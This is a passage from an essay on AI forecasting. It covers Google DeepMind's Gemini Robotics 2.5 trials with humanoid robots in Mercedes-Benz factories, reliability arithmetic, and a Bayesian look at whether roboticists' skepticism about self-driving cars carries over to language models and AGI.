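### What humanoids could do by November 2026

In January 2026, Brooks wrote that many humanoid robot companies had not shown their robots doing any practical work. That November, Google DeepMind announced a robot-control model that had done some practical work. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) describes it as the company's most capable model for turning images and instructions into movement.

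Google tested it on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, using Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoid robots. One AI model tracked the overall job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands, according to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026). The robots picked loose metal brackets out of bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them, succeeding 96 percent of the time.

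A 96 percent success rate is between one and two nines by Karpathy's count. If the figure refers to single brackets and a container holds 20 of them, the robot would fill only about 44 percent of containers without a mistake (0.96²⁰). Cutting the failure rate from 4 percent to 0.1 percent would make failures 40 times rarer, which is 1.6 tenfold reductions. At two years per tenfold reduction, that would take a little over three years, much less than the ten years in the driving example.

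These are only illustrations, because Google did not publish the number of attempts, the length of the tests or the speed of the line, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 noted in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). A robot that is right 96 percent of the time but works at a quarter of a person's speed may not be worth buying. Google calls the project a proof of concept.

Its laboratory results were less even. The technology outlet 智东西 (2026), in *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%*, compares the new model with its predecessor on three household tasks:

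| Task | Earlier model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Closing the lid of a toolbox | 0 percent | 93 percent |
| Taking down a hanging mug and putting it on a table | 29 percent | 75 percent |
| Sweeping rubbish into a dustpan with a brush | 0 percent | 52 percent |

This rapid progress counts against the idea that physical skills must always improve slowly. But a robot that fails to sweep up rubbish in almost half of its attempts is far from useful for housework, and a good demonstration can reach only the early nines of reliability, such as 90% or 99%.

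General-purpose language models have also begun to control robots. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested them on ten household and industrial tasks, using a simulated humanoid, the Unitree G1. No one can get hurt in a simulation, and a simulator may leave out some of the ways real objects slip, bend or jam.

Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they have to control a robot's joints directly, but do much better when they supervise a separate controller that engineers have already trained to handle the movement. Newer models had improved considerably, but they still could not control humanoids without such a controller. This gap between choosing a movement and carrying it out supports Brooks's view that success with language won't automatically produce skillful robot hands.

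The results so far suggest that humanoids will reach factories well before homes. A factory robot that drops a bracket can pick up another one, but a home robot that drops an elderly person can kill them. A factory can also keep people away from the robot, and it limits where and how the robot works, much as an operating domain does for a Level 4 car. A humanoid company could therefore build a real business in factories over the next few years while every promise about household robots fails.

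### Whether the roboticists' success carries over

Some people think that because the skeptical roboticists were right that driverless cars would be late, perhaps we should also believe their doubts about language models or AGI. Whether this follows depends on why they were right about cars.

There are three possible explanations for why the skeptical roboticists were right about self-driving cars. They may be good judges of all AI. They may be good judges only of physical AI, such as cars and robots, because they know how hard it is to make machines work in the real world. Or they may have no special skill and tend to predict delays. The table gives invented probabilities for each explanation, before and after learning that the cars were late.

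| Explanation | Before | Chance that their forecast of a delay comes true | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good judges of all AI | 30 percent | 80 percent | 37.5 percent |
| Good judges of physical AI only | 30 percent | 80 percent | 37.5 percent |
| No special skill | 40 percent | 40 percent | 25 percent |

Bayes' rule gives the last column. For "good judges of all AI", the calculation is:

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4) = 0.24 / 0.64 = 37.5 percent

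The delay is a reason to trust the roboticists somewhat more, because it makes it less likely that they have no special skill. But it can't show whether their skill extends beyond physical AI, because the delay was equally likely either way. Another ten missed dates for driverless cars would not change this.

Only forecasts about AI without a body can help show whether roboticists are good judges of all AI or only of physical AI. Suppose they had predicted in 2018 that AI would not settle any famous open problem in mathematics before 2040. The forecast would have had perhaps a 20 percent chance of failing if they were good judges of all AI, and the chance might have been 50 percent if they were not. The results of 2026 would have proved the forecast wrong. The probability that they are good judges of all AI would then fall from 37.5 to about 19 percent, and the probability that they are good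 judges of physical AI only would rise to about 48 percent.

Brooks's record contains little evidence of this kind. In 2018 he predicted that the next big thing in AI would arrive no earlier than 2023 and that its key paper had already appeared. Large language models fit both parts, since researchers published the design behind them in June 2017 and the models became widely popular around 2023. But Brooks writes that he had no idea it would be language models and that he was lucky with the date, so his prediction doesn't show much skill at judging that technology.

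His current forecast about language models is more specific. He expects that until 2036 their success will depend on mechanisms that keep them "boxed in" and on models that can explain which data led to an answer. He bases this partly on his first use of ChatGPT, for help with a compiler, when it gave him detailed instructions for using library functions that did not exist. He considers the newer coding assistants a good example of boxing in that works. The forecast could eventually help test his judgment outside robotics, but "boxed in" is vague enough that people may disagree about whether he was right.

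Both explanations imply that his prediction about humanoid hands will probably be right, so we can't use it to decide between them. If robots become dexterous much sooner than he expects, that would count against both explanations.

Brooks is wary of forecasting outside his field. At the end of 2017, when Bitcoin cost more than $12,000, he almost predicted when it would fall to $200, but he left the prediction out because he knew nothing about cryptocurrency prices. He still tells himself to make predictions only "in fields where I know something". He has worked in AI for 50 years, so he can reasonably say that language models belong to his field. But much of that experience was with robots, and it is unclear how much it helps with other kinds of AI.

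A better test would compare dated forecasts, preferably with probabilities, from roboticists and from researchers who build language models on the same questions about robots, software and mathematics. Whoever ran the test would have to choose the forecasters without knowing how they had done, because people tend to remember the skeptics who turned out to be right. The roboticists' success with cars would be a good reason to trust them about AGI if they did better on all three subjects, but a poor one if they did better on robots and worse on software and mathematics.

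Such a test could also check whether the people closest to a technology judge it best. The three self-driving engineers whom Christiano consulted are evidence that they do, since they thought his bets were crazy and he lost. This idea would favor language-model researchers on questions about language models, although their careers and investments depend on rapid progress. But it does not fit the history of driverless cars very well. When Urmson committed his team to making sure that his son would never need a license, he had been building driverless cars since at least 2007.
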